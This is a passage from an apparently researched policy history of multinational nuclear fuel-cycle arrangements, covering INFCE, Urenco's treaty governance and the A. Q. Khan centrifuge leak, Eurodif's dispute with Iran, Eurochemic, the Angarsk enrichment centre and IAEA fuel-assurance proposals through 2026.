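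The slowdown therefore also removed much of the demand that would have paid for joint plants.

### Who won the argument

Many people saw INFCE as a defeat for the United States. The Commission of the European Communities told its member governments that the results had largely confirmed their policy of keeping open the option of recycling plutonium. It thought the American search for radically new fuel cycles was unlikely to succeed. Hansard (1980) records an MP asking whether the study had vindicated Britain's stand on reprocessing. Donnelly, of the Library of Congress, also found that INFCE's recommendations diverged from American policy.

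American officials disputed this. Hanrahan told his commissioners that people were mischaracterizing the results, and drafted a reply for them to use. He pointed out in the draft that INFCE had found that spent fuel could be stored safely for long periods, that direct disposal was realistic, and that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money at best. Gerard Smith, the American ambassador at the final conference, said that no country necessarily agreed with every statement in the reports.

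INFCE can also be defended as a useful delay, because it kept governments talking while reactor orders slowed. By 1980, a rush to build reprocessing plants looked less likely. But the participants had agreed that the study would not bind them, so it is hard to credit it with stopping anyone from building one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's export restrictions probably did more. Its members had also agreed in 1976 to encourage buyers of sensitive plants to accept supplier or multinational involvement. In practice, according to the Arms Control Association's account, they almost entirely stopped selling such plants to countries that did not already have the technology.

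A more sceptical reading is that each government used the study to defend its own programme. The list of chairs supports this. Japan and Britain, which both reprocessed, led the group on reprocessing, and the Soviet Union, which was developing breeders, helped to lead the group on breeders. The United States took the group on alternatives. The need for consensus also favoured conclusions that excluded no option. But the chairs may not have got everything they wanted, since the reports stated that recycling in ordinary reactors would save little money.

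This last reading best explains the vague wording on proliferation, and the Europeans were right that Carter had failed to win an endorsement of his policy. But market conditions later supported his policy more than the experts had. Over the following decades, governments that had insisted on the right to recycle plutonium found they had less use for it than they had expected.

### The Committee on Assurances of Supply and the 1987 conference

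INFCE also examined how to make foreign fuel reliable enough that countries would not want their own plants. It found that supplies had seldom stopped, and that stoppages had caused delay and expense but not damaged power production. Customers were more worried about governments changing the terms of existing contracts. Some suppliers had added new non-proliferation conditions and held up deliveries, or threatened to, while they negotiated.

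The working group on supply considered two kinds of backup. In an emergency network, power companies would set aside part of their stocks to lend to one another. An international fuel bank would hold natural and low-enriched uranium for customers whose contracts had failed for reasons other than a breach of their non-proliferation promises. Either would have to release fuel promptly and automatically. But suppliers also wanted their own non-proliferation concerns taken fully into account, and the group could not settle how to combine this with prompt, automatic release.

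In June 1980 the IAEA's board created the Committee on Assurances of Supply to continue this work as a negotiation between governments. Its task was to make nuclear trade more predictable under "mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation". In May 1985, after sixteen sessions, the committee had a draft of twelve principles, though some delegations still had reservations about parts of it.

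The draft shows how far apart the governments remained on several points:

- **Who qualified for supply.** A state would have to make a binding promise not to spread nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. But it could choose the form of the promise, and the draft mentioned national declarations alongside treaties such as the NPT. It also did not specify whether safeguards had to cover all of a state's nuclear activities or only what it had bought.
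- **Who could change the terms.** Suppliers and customers would change agreements only by mutual consent. This would have protected customers from new conditions, but INFCE had already found that governments were unlikely to give up the power to intervene.
- **Who controlled used fuel.** Some suppliers kept the right to approve reprocessing or resale of fuel they had sold. The draft required them to use this right predictably and as agreed, without saying when they could refuse.
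- **Who could own sensitive plants.** Every state would keep the right to choose its own fuel cycle. A guarantee of foreign fuel would therefore not require a customer to give up enrichment or reprocessing.

Even the meaning of "non-proliferation" was unsettled. All members accepted the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but the draft let members of the NPT and the Latin American treaty define the term by those treaties. The treaties bound only the states that had joined them, so India could support the aim without accepting the NPT.

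The committee ended in 1987 without agreement. The IAEA's experts later blamed the failure of this and similar efforts mainly on disputes over the promises and conditions that would entitle a state to take part. A United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy met the same year, after seven years of preparation, but could not reach specific conclusions because governments lacked a political consensus. By the end of the decade, efforts to create multilateral arrangements had largely died out.

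## Owning and running an enrichment plant together at Urenco

While governments debated regional centres and plutonium stores in the 1970s, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were enriching uranium together. They signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to pool their work on gas centrifuges, and it took effect on 19 July 1971. Their company, Urenco, now has a plant in each partner country and one in the United States. In the 1970s a Pakistani metallurgist, A. Q. Khan, took centrifuge designs from one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, and the technology later reached Iran, Libya and North Korea.

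### Why three governments joined their programmes

By 1970 the three countries had each made progress on centrifuges separately, and each could have built a plant for its own reactors. According to the IAEA's expert group, that would have given each a secure supply of enriched uranium but not a cheap one. Together they could share the cost of development, serve their combined home market and sell abroad if their prices were competitive. In the treaty's preamble, printed in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), they said they expected nuclear power to grow rapidly and wanted Europe to have substantial enrichment capacity.

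There was also a political reason. West Germany had renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954, but an enrichment plant on its soil was a sensitive idea because it would have given the country a way to make bomb material. The partners avoided the problem by building the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, in a plant owned jointly by the Dutch and Germans and run by an international team. The German plant at Gronau, about 30 kilometres from Almelo, opened only in 1985, according to junge Welt's *Den Haag hängt mit drin*. The three governments also believed that multinational management under their joint supervision would keep the material and technology from spreading.

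The partners' main motive was still the profit they expected, which made Urenco easier to start than the schemes under discussion in Vienna. All three already had the technology, so none had to teach it to a country that lacked it.

### Who decides what

The treaty keeps political decisions separate from business ones. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the enterprise. Each government has one representative with one vote, every decision must be unanimous, and the chair passes to a different government each year. The Committee can give the company binding directives.

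| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Safeguards, secrecy classification and security procedures | Joint Committee |
| Whether a foreign customer is suitable | Joint Committee |
| Technology transfers, licences and exports outside the three countries | Joint Committee |
| Sites for major plants | Joint Committee |
| Which companies belong to the enterprise, and on what terms | Joint Committee |
| Agreements with other states | The three governments, after advice from the Committee |
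| Changes to the treaty | The three governments, each in writing |
| Prices, contracts and daily operation | Urenco's management |

When Urenco sells to a new country, its managers find the customer and negotiate the price. The Joint Committee considers whether the country is suitable and which safeguards will apply, and Urenco can deliver only if all three governments agree. The managers and shareholders judge whether the sale makes commercial sense. Until the partners had built their first 350,000 SWU of annual capacity, the Committee also had to approve major financial terms in the main contracts between the joint companies.

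The veto caused less trouble in Urenco's Joint Committee than in the Baruch Plan talks, because using it there usually means only that some technology is not transferred or a plant is not built. This can be expensive, but it does not endanger the other partners. They were also allies, so none had to fear a hostile majority.

The IAEA's experts thought the separation had worked well and had never disrupted operations. But it limits what a government knows about a company it partly owns. The Dutch finance minister is the shareholder of the company that holds the Dutch third of Urenco. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the government explained that contracts are a matter for Urenco's management and that the state, as a shareholder, has no insight into them. This keeps ministers out of pricing but makes it harder for parliament to question them about a controversial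 customer.

#### Exclusivity, disputes and withdrawal

The partners promised not to exploit centrifuges commercially outside the joint enterprise. A government that wants to start new commercial research must first offer the project to the enterprise, and can go ahead alone only if the enterprise has not accepted within four months. It must then offer the results in the same way before using them. These rules cover only commercial work, so they do not prevent a partner from doing its own military research. However, the partner needs the other partners' agreement to use their information for that research.

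The treaty also protects a partner whose demand grows faster than the others'. Urenco's companies must do their best to fill orders from customers in the three countries. If the enterprise and the other partners will not pay for the extra capacity an order requires, the customer's own government or companies can supply the missing money, and the enterprise must then accept the order.

Disputes about the meaning of the treaty go first to the Joint Committee and then to the governments. If the governments cannot agree, any of those involved can ask for arbitration by three arbitrators, whose majority decision is final. But any partner can block arbitration on security grounds, so no outsider can force a government to disclose what it considers secret.

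A partner can withdraw on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years, a condition met by July 1981. The governments must then negotiate the consequences, since the treaty does not specify who keeps which assets. The rules on weapons, safeguards and secrecy stay in force until the governments make other arrangements. This is stricter than the NPT, under which a country that withdraws also ends its safeguards agreement.

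### From equal shares to one company

The three partners planned to develop a single centrifuge and use it in plants they would own equally. By 1974 they had given up on a single design because each had invested heavily in its own machine and refused to write that off. They agreed that each could continue with its own machine and that they would see which worked best for later plants. Because they put off the choice, three technical teams remained, each able to design and build centrifuges without the others. If the aim had been to leave no state with a complete enrichment industry of its own, the teams would have had to merge before the partners had invested so much in separate machines.

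Equal ownership ended soon afterward. The table shows what each formula would have meant for a plant costing 300 million, assuming the two partners outside the host country split their share evenly.

| Formula | Partner in the host country | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, from the start | 100 million | 100 million |
| Two-thirds national, by the mid-1970s | 200 million | 50 million |
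| 90 per cent national, later | 270 million | 15 million |
| One company, from 1993 | Urenco owns every plant, and each partner has a third of Urenco | |

Under equal shares, a country that needed no more capacity would have had to pay a third of the cost of its neighbour's new plant. The partners disagreed about when to build and how to sell, and the two-thirds formula let the partner that wanted a plant pay most of its cost. It also gave the others less reason to watch the plant closely, because they had invested less in it. With 90 per cent national ownership, Urenco was a partnership of three national companies, each with its own designers, factories and operating staff.

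Joint political control survived this because the Joint Committee's powers did not depend on who had paid for a plant. A government that owned only a few per cent of a plant could still block an export from it. The partners could therefore loosen their business ties without renegotiating the treaty, and joint ownership was less essential to joint control than was assumed in the original plan. But for some fifteen years the partners lost their day-to-day presence inside one another's plants, and with it the scrutiny that Pellaud valued.

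In 1993 the partners put all the plants back under a single owner with multinational management. Cost was probably part of the reason, because three sets of engineers working on the same problem must have been expensive for a company competing with much larger American, French and Russian suppliers.

### Dividing the work between countries

After 1993 Urenco based its management and plant design in Britain, its centrifuge manufacturing in the Netherlands and its centrifuge research in Germany. A government that seized the plant on its territory would have only part of the industry. The IAEA's experts thought that a country leaving Urenco could take over its national plant and keep running it, but would struggle to make and assemble centrifuges for new capacity or to rebuild its research.

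This would hinder a government that wanted a growing enrichment industry. It would do less to stop one that wanted a few bombs quickly, because the existing machines would still run and a lack of new centrifuges would matter little over a few months.

Urenco was not a hard test of this protection, because Britain already had nuclear weapons, and West Germany and the Netherlands relied on the United States to defend them through NATO. The greater danger came from someone who had access to the technology but worked for none of the partners.

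### The Khan leak

Khan had studied in Europe and in 1972 joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. His security clearance was limited, but he visited the Almelo plant without proper authorization. In 1974, after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help build a bomb. That autumn FDO asked him to translate documents about an advanced German centrifuge, and he worked on them at Almelo for about two weeks. A colleague, the photographer Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned the firm, with little effect. In 1975 FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, and in December he left for Pakistan and did not come back.

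Khan took drawings and also knew which European companies made the parts and materials. Pakistan bought much of what it needed from them, since export controls at the time covered complete centrifuges better than components. Pakistan's first production centrifuge, the P-1, was based on a Dutch design, and its successor, the P-2, on a German one. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could make HEU for weapons. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

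Khan then began using his buying network to sell. Iran bought P-1 designs and parts in 1987, and its standard centrifuge, the IR-1, descends from them. North Korea acquired centrifuge technology from the network in the 1990s. Libya ordered parts for thousands of machines before it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments had intercepted a shipment. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The IAEA's expert group presumably had him in mind a year later when it described nuclear supply networks as "alarmingly well organized".

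#### Joint ownership or poor security?

Joint ownership accounts for some of the damage. German documents were at a Dutch site because the two countries were working together, so Khan, whom a Dutch firm had hired, could read the secrets of both. Without the partnership, he would probably have left with only the Dutch design. In a shared project, one careless contractor in any partner country can expose the other partners' secrets. The Joint Committee could set rules on classification, but national authorities and individual companies had to enforce them.

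Ordinary security failures explain more of it. FDO would have worked on centrifuges for a purely national Dutch programme too, and could have given Khan the same access to the Dutch machine, the design that Pakistan used first and that spread furthest. The firm let him work beyond his clearance and was slow to act on a warning, and the treaty required neither. The Dutch may also have let him go deliberately. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the American Central Intelligence Agency had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could follow his activities. Lubbers's account would shift some of the blame to people outside Urenco, but it rests mainly on his own recollection.

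The partners had promised in the treaty to ensure that their technology would not help any state without nuclear weapons to get them, and they unintentionally broke that promise. The leak also shows a limit to the argument that partners in a joint plant will watch one another. Khan was acting for a government with no seat on the Committee, so the partners' scrutiny of each other's governments would not have caught him.

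### Building plants abroad without giving away the machine

In later ventures the partners tried to sell the use of centrifuges without sharing the ability to make them. In 1992 the three governments and the United States signed the Treaty of Washington, which set terms for a joint venture using the European process on American soil. umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012) reproduces the text. The four governments' arrangements specify what secret information can enter the United States so that it can license, build and operate the plant, and control any information that flows back to Urenco. The plant was originally planned for Louisiana but was built in Eunice, New Mexico, and started production in 2010.

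France was a harder case because its nuclear company, Areva (now Orano), was a competitor. Areva wanted centrifuges to replace the old diffusion plant of Eurodif, the French-led consortium. The Treaty of Cardiff of 2005 allowed Urenco and Areva to share one manufacturer, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). Urenco licensed its centrifuge technology to ETC, which develops and makes the machines for both owners, according to the preamble of a later agreement published by the UK government. The Treaty of Cardiff protects know-how, equipment and components, including anything that could help someone build a centrifuge factory. The European Commission insisted that Urenco and Areva continue to compete in selling enriched uranium.

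This is a form of black-box operation, in which a country gets a plant's output without access to its technology. ETC supplies and installs the centrifuges, and the people who run the plant do not learn how to design or make them. When Areva planned its own plant in the United States, the governments signed another treaty. The text held by the Laka Foundation shows that this treaty left the Washington agreement in force for Eunice.

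Black boxes would have made Khan's task harder, since a translator at an operating plant would have had no reason to see manufacturing drawings. They give less protection against a host government, which could seize the plant and take a centrifuge apart. The partners have never had to rely on them for that protection, because the United States and France both had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment technology before the first Urenco machine arrived, and so had little to gain from stealing it. The arrangement would matter more, and be riskier, in a country that had neither nuclear weapons nor enrichment technology.

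### Whether states still need to steal the design

Keeping centrifuge designs secret is less useful if a state can develop its own. The IAEA's experts thought most industrialized countries could, and Urenco's history supports this, since three medium-sized countries had centrifuge programmes before they signed a treaty. Simple centrifuges can also be enough. The experts observed in 2005 that Russia's enrichment industry, the world's largest at about 20 million SWU a year, used short and fairly simple machines that needed little maintenance.

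The buyers of Khan's technology struggled to use it. Iran had his designs from 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Libya had money, drawings and crates of parts but never got a working plant. Making centrifuge rotors that spin fast enough without breaking takes skilled workers and long practice as well as drawings. But Iran was working under sanctions and partly in secret, and Libya had very little industry, while Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had strong engineering industries and no need to hide their programmes.

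A country's ability to make centrifuges therefore depends more on its industry than on access to Urenco's secrets. Protecting the designs can slow an industrially weaker state by years and deny it the more efficient machines, but it does little to stop a state with good engineers and enough time.

### Capacity, ownership and military use in 2026

Urenco is now much larger than when the IAEA's group studied it. In 2005 its three European plants had a combined capacity of 6 million SWU a year. Almelo alone had reached 5.1 million by January 2025, and two new production lines should bring it to about 6.6 million in 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). Urenco told POWER, for *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*, that its Eunice plant can produce about 4.3 million, roughly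 a third of American demand, though the panel gives a figure of 4.9 million for 2023. Urenco is adding 700,000 SWU there by 2027, and in June 2026 it announced another 2.1 million, due to start up between 2032 and 2036.

Urenco plans to add 4.6 million SWU of capacity across all its sites by 2036. It reported orders worth €27.3 billion in its *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026), up from €21.3 billion six months earlier. Enrichment was selling for about $200 per SWU, roughly twice the price in 2005. Urenco's problem in 2026 is building capacity fast enough, whereas the partners in many failed schemes struggled to find customers.

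The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco. Two German power companies, E.ON and RWE, own the remaining third through a holding company, according to World Nuclear News' *Costain chosen to upgrade UK enrichment plant*. The treaty allows this because each government can nominate a commercial company to hold its share, so private shareholders can obstruct governments.

In April 2013 Britain said it would go ahead with selling some or all of its share, after its Dutch and German partners had agreed, Reuters reported in *UK says to proceed with plans to sell Urenco stake*. The Dutch government also stopped treating its stake as permanent, and members of parliament later asked what new legal protections justified this, according to the Tweede Kamer. Talks on restructuring Urenco collapsed in 2016. The governments wanted a new legal structure that ruled out a stock market listing,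 and E.ON and RWE refused to sign because it would have made their shares worth less and almost impossible to sell, according to Sterling and Steitz in *Urenco restructuring collapses as German owners block deal*. The company might have been worth up to €10 billion at the time.

#### Uranium for the British navy

By 2026 Britain had asked Urenco to support its military enrichment programme, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister wrote to parliament about the matter on 29 June (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2026). junge Welt reported that his government had agreed to let Urenco supply enriched uranium to the British armed forces from 1 September. The work would be done only at Capenhurst, the British site, and the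 fuel was probably for submarines.

The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies to produce "weapons grade uranium for the manufacture of nuclear weapons". The ban does not cover submarine fuel, because it is not a weapon, although the IAEA's experts noted that navies customarily use uranium enriched to about 93 per cent, the same level as for bombs. Unlike the rule in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the Almelo ban depends on how the owner intends to use the uranium, which is much harder to verify. The treaty also requires unanimous consent for exports outside the three countries, but has no similar clause for supplying one of the partners. Each government can therefore stop Urenco from supplying other countries more easily than it can stop a partner from using the company for its own purposes.

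The Dutch minister told parliament that the government had to agree because the treaty and international law allowed the British request, and that it would also help the security of the Netherlands and its allies. The Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive critical of nuclear energy, argued that the treaty did leave the government a choice. It accused the minister of giving up the strict separation between civilian and military use, and feared that Capenhurst might enrich uranium to weapon grade without outside checks. The Dutch may have been freer to refuse than their minister suggested, but he was right that the treaty contains no general ban on military work.

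#### The proposed German purchase

In November 2026 the German government was planning to buy the third of Urenco that E.ON and RWE own. The draft federal budget for 2027 included up to €4 billion for energy shareholdings, and one source said this money was for Urenco, according to Reuters' *L'Allemagne envisagerait de racheter les participations de RWE et d'E.ON*. Paying the full amount would value Urenco at about €12 billion. The source did not expect a deal before mid-2027, and the government and the companies declined to comment.

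E.ON and RWE have little reason to stay. Germany shut its last nuclear power station in 2023, and the companies reportedly also disliked Urenco's growing military work (Käckenhoff and Hansen 2026, in *Medien*). The government's motives are less clear. Sources told Reuters that it wanted more influence over European nuclear deterrence. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Britain had asked Germany to keep the company in European hands after American interest in buying a stake. Both reports could be true. The NPT and the agreement that opened the way to German reunification in 1990 still bar Germany from making nuclear weapons. In 1970 Germany's partners thought it wiser to put German enrichment capacity in the Netherlands, but by 2026 one of them, Britain, was reportedly asking the German state to own more of Urenco.

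## Sharing the output but not the technology at Eurodif and Angarsk

Urenco's partners shared both their plants and their knowledge of centrifuges. In 1973 France set up the Eurodif consortium, whose partners would help pay for one large enrichment plant in France and take its uranium, but only France would know how the plant worked. Russia applied a similar rule in 2007, when it opened the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia to other countries.

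### How Eurodif worked

The IAEA's expert group lists Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain as Eurodif's members from the start. This may not be quite right, as Lowry (2013) writes on his blog that Sweden was an original shareholder and that its 10 per cent went to Iran in 1975. According to Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, a report for the US government described the shares as "changeable" and gave the figures for 1977. The table applies those figures to the plant's nominal capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year.

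| Shareholder | Share in 1977 | Matching output, SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| France, directly | 28% | 3.0 million |
| Italy | 25% | 2.7 million |
| Sofidif, a holding company 60% French and 40% Iranian | 25% | 2.7 million, of which Iran's part was 1.1 million |
| Belgium | 11% | 1.2 million |
| Spain | 11% | 1.2 million |

Each member's investment matched its share of the output. The plant, at Tricastin, used gaseous diffusion, and France kept secret how it made the porous barriers. A partner could receive fuel for decades without learning anything that would help it build a plant, so the IAEA's group preferred this arrangement for states without enrichment know-how. France already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from seizing the plant.

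Eurodif's partners had less protection than Urenco's. French law alone governed Eurodif's operation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, whereas a treaty between governments covers Urenco and provides for arbitration.

### Italy's surplus

The IAEA's group puts Italy's original share of production at 23 per cent, or about 2.5 million SWU a year. That would have supplied about two dozen large reactors at the rate the world's reactors used enrichment in 2004. Italy built far fewer. It had agreed to take and pay for its share whether or not it needed the fuel, and it tried to renegotiate.

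The take-and-pay rule made sense because an enrichment plant is expensive to build, and if one member could stop buying, the others would have to cover its share of the cost. But the rule left each country to bear the whole risk of a wrong forecast, and governments in the 1970s expected many more reactors than they built. In 1975 the members even formed a second consortium, Coredif, to consider building another plant of the same kind, though Eurodif never had more than one. Iran was to hold 20 per cent of Coredif directly and about another 5 per cent through Eurodif.

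France's share grew as Italy and Iran pulled back, which made Eurodif less multinational, but the company survived. By the mid-2000s it was selling fuel for almost 100 reactors around the world. Members might have avoided much of the trouble if they could have resold unwanted output or reduced their shares on terms fixed in advance.

### The dispute with Iran

In 1974 the Shah's government lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build the plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the output. In 1977, when it had no power reactor in operation, Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

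After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government had little interest in nuclear power. In April it cancelled two French reactors at Darkhovin, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. It also cancelled the agreement with Eurodif and stopped paying. Eurodif's plant started up the same year.

Iran wanted its loan back with interest, and French companies wanted compensation for the cancelled orders. The companies asked French courts to freeze the loan repayments due to Iran. In April 1982 a court considered whether Iran's immunity as a sovereign state protected the money, according to the law report *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021). In late 1986 the two governments agreed to international arbitration and a partial repayment of $330 million. Iran's parliament approved the agreement in May 1987, according to MEES's *Financial and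 Banking News*.

The French and Iranian foreign ministers were about to sign a final settlement in Paris in July 1991 when the Iranian minister asked for enriched uranium as well. The signing was called off, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990.

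The settlement at the end of 1991 brought Iran's total reimbursement to $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. That is a return of roughly 3 per cent a year over 17 years, well below American inflation in the period. Iran kept its indirect stake in Eurodif, but according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), the 1991 agreements gave it no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. In 2007 France blocked Iran's dividends because the UN Security Council had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organization.

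#### Who broke the bargain

Iran cites Eurodif as proof that foreign fuel supplies are unreliable and that Iran must have its own enrichment plants. The argument has some merit. By 1991 Iran wanted the fuel and still owned part of the company, but France refused to supply it at a time when Western countries were imposing sanctions on Iran. The supply contract had expired, but that does not fully explain the refusal, since the two governments were renegotiating the rest of their agreement and could have renewed the supply terms too.

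The French case is that Iran cancelled first. Eurodif did not cut off a paying customer, and in 1991 Iran still had no working power reactor. Iran had also bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987, which counts against the claim that France's refusal drove Iran to enrich for itself. Iranian officials could answer that by then they had already spent eight years trying to recover their money.

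Iran received no fuel in the 1980s because of its own decisions, and politics probably explains much of why it could not come back. The case is a poor test of a supply guarantee because Iran had given up its contract before the plant could deliver much. It is better evidence of what a shareholding is worth. Iran had no practical way to turn its shares into uranium, because the plant, the money and the courts that first heard the dispute were all in France, and Iran held its stake through a company with a French majority.

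The IAEA's group nevertheless credited Eurodif with giving its *European* partners "irrevocable security of supply". Those partners were on good terms with France, so they rarely had to test the guarantee.

### Relying on the host when the technology changes

Keeping the technology secret from partners also makes it harder for them to judge a major investment. When Areva decided to replace Eurodif's diffusion plant with Urenco's centrifuges, the other shareholders could take part in the broad decision, but they could not see a detailed assessment of the technical risks and had to rely entirely on the host's confidential one. The IAEA's group thought partners with a lot of money at stake might find this unacceptable, and considered Urenco's arrangement clearly better in this respect.

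In Eurodif's case the risk was modest, because the technology was already in commercial use. The risk can be much greater, as it was with the plant that an American company, USEC, was planning in 2005. Its centrifuges, about 12 metres tall and far larger than Urenco's, had never operated on a commercial scale. USEC expected the plant to reach 3.5 million SWU a year in 2011, but in 2026 Urenco's plant in New Mexico was still the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States. A partner in such a project, with no access to the design, would have had to trust the company's forecast.

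One remedy would be to let a few independent engineers, cleared by the host, examine the design and tell the partners only whether the cost and schedule were credible. The partners would still have to trust the engineers, but they would no longer depend on the judgement of the company asking for their money.

### Eurochemic taught its members instead

Unlike Eurodif, Eurochemic, a company that reprocessed spent fuel at Mol in Belgium, set out to spread know-how. Thirteen Western European governments signed its founding convention in December 1957. Its purposes included research and training specialists, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels*. At the time, only Britain and France had reprocessing plants in Western Europe, and the other members wanted to learn this promising technology without each paying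 for a plant.

Eurochemic's pilot plant opened in 1966 and handled many types of fuel. By 1974 it had reprocessed 181.5 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium and separated 677 kilograms of plutonium, according to Eurochemic's website. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so even this small plant separated enough for about 80 bombs.

Some members had hoped that Eurochemic would become the centre of a European reprocessing industry, but it was too small. Its capacity was some 70 tonnes a year, while the plants planned at Windscale in England and La Hague in France would each handle 800, according to a decision by the European Commission (1976). France and West Germany chose to develop reprocessing nationally, although both kept their shares in Eurochemic. In 1971 British, French and German reprocessors formed a cartel, United Reprocessors, to divide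 a market that already had too much capacity. Eurochemic depended on many governments for money and decisions, which made it harder to compete, and it stopped reprocessing in the mid-1970s.

More than 190 employees maintained the plant for another ten years in case it reopened. Belgium agreed in principle in 1978 to take it over for its own needs, but the plant closed for good in 1985. The member governments kept managing the waste together during that time, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996).

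People often cite Eurochemic's closure as proof that multinational plants do not work. The IAEA's group disagreed, because Eurochemic had trained people and given its members a start in the industry, as its founders intended. But it was badly designed for limiting reprocessing, because it taught members skills that made them less dependent on it and did not bar them from building their own plants. Eurodif avoided this problem by not sharing its technology with its partners, but that also gave them less reason to stay once they no longer needed the fuel.

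### The Angarsk centre

Russia's centre grew out of an offer to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil, which Iran turned down. In January 2006 President Vladimir Putin proposed a network of enrichment centres open to other countries on equal terms. Russia and Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement for the first centre in August 2007. They chose Angarsk because its enrichment plant had no military history and was the only one in Russia outside a closed city. The plant is the smallest of Russia's four, with a capacity of 2.6 million SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

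Russia planned to keep 51 per cent of the shares in the Angarsk center and sell the rest. Kazakhstan took 10 per cent, and Armenia joined in 2008 with the same share. Ukraine was to receive 10 per cent for an estimated $200 million, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is finally joining the Angarsk center* (2010).

Loukianova, in *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, described the terms as they stood in 2008:

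- Members must belong to the NPT, comply with their non-proliferation commitments and give up developing enrichment at home.
- In return they get enrichment services, dividends and a place on the management board, where the IAEA is an observer.
- Russia keeps the centrifuge technology to itself, as a "black box".

The centre bought enrichment from the company that ran the Angarsk plant and installed no centrifuges of its own, so its members owned part of a trading company rather than part of the plant. Eurodif's partners had at least owned shares in the company that had the machines. Russia was willing to let the IAEA safeguard the uranium but wanted to protect its technology during inspections, and in late 2008 it was still unclear who would pay for the inspections. Angarsk also holds a separate fuel reserve for countries whose supply fails.

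Yudin thought that ownership, profits and a say in decisions might attract customers more than a back-up supply would, because the market already supplied fuel reliably. He also warned against requiring customers to give up their rights. The Angarsk centre tested both ideas by offering members a stake but requiring them to forgo enrichment. Few countries accepted. Uzbekistan declined, and in October 2026 the centre still listed only Russia, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine, all former Soviet republics.

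Even Kazakhstan may have cared more about access than ownership. Its state company, Kazatomprom, owned half of a separate enrichment venture with Russia. In 2020 Kazatomprom sold all but one of its shares in the venture for €90 million, and kept the last one to preserve its right to buy enrichment.

#### After the invasion of Ukraine

In 2007 Russia told the IAEA that a country meeting its non-proliferation commitments must receive the promised services "whatever changes take place in the international situation". In 2022 it invaded Ukraine, one of the centre's shareholders. Ukraine ended its nuclear safety agreements with Russia that June, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine terminates Russia nuclear agreements* (2022). Energoatom, the state company that runs Ukraine's reactors, said it had completely given up Russian nuclear materials and services. Ukraine is still listed as a member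 of the centre, but its stake is probably of little use to it.

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has otherwise largely kept its reputation as a reliable supplier, according to OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports* (2026). Russia limited exports of enriched uranium to the United States after the Americans restricted imports, but OSW says the Russian limits have had no effect in practice. Armenia and Kazakhstan may therefore see less reason for alarm than Ukraine.

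Ukraine could stop buying from Russia because Energoatom had contracts with Urenco and the Canadian uranium company Cameco. Ukraine had once considered enriching uranium itself, but Angarsk's terms required it to give up that option. Without other suppliers, it would have had to either buy fuel from the country that had invaded it or run short.

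## Offering guaranteed fuel to states that forgo their own plants

The Angarsk centre offered a share in an enrichment business to states that gave up enriching uranium at home, but few accepted. From 2003 governments also discussed a simpler exchange, in which a state would forgo its own plant and receive an assurance of fuel supply. These discussions led to fuel reserves in Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States. The IAEA owns the reserve in Kazakhstan, which states can use without giving up enrichment.

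### ElBaradei's proposal and the expert group

ElBaradei made his proposal for multilateral control at the IAEA's General Conference in September 2003 and repeated it in The Economist a month later. He coupled it with assured supplies of fuel, and later divided the plan into three steps, which Yudin quotes:

1. Set up a system that guarantees fuel for power reactors and, if necessary, the reactors themselves.
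2. Put all new enrichment and reprocessing plants under multilateral control.
3. Convert all existing national plants to multilateral control.

The first step would take away no one's rights. The second would bind mainly states without plants, and the third would bind the states that already had them. A state that accepted the second step would therefore have to trust the plant owners to take the third, much as the Soviet Union in 1946 would have had to trust the United States to disarm at the end. In 2011 Yudin found that no owner of the technology had shown any inclination to discuss converting its plants.

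The expert group that ElBaradei appointed in 2004 met for four separate weeks between August 2004 and February 2005. Its members served in a personal capacity and did not all agree on which options were desirable. The IAEA's report suggested five approaches, to be introduced gradually:

1. Strengthen the commercial market with long-term contracts, fuel leasing and commercial fuel banks, backed by governments.
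2. Create international supply guarantees, with the IAEA perhaps running a fuel bank.
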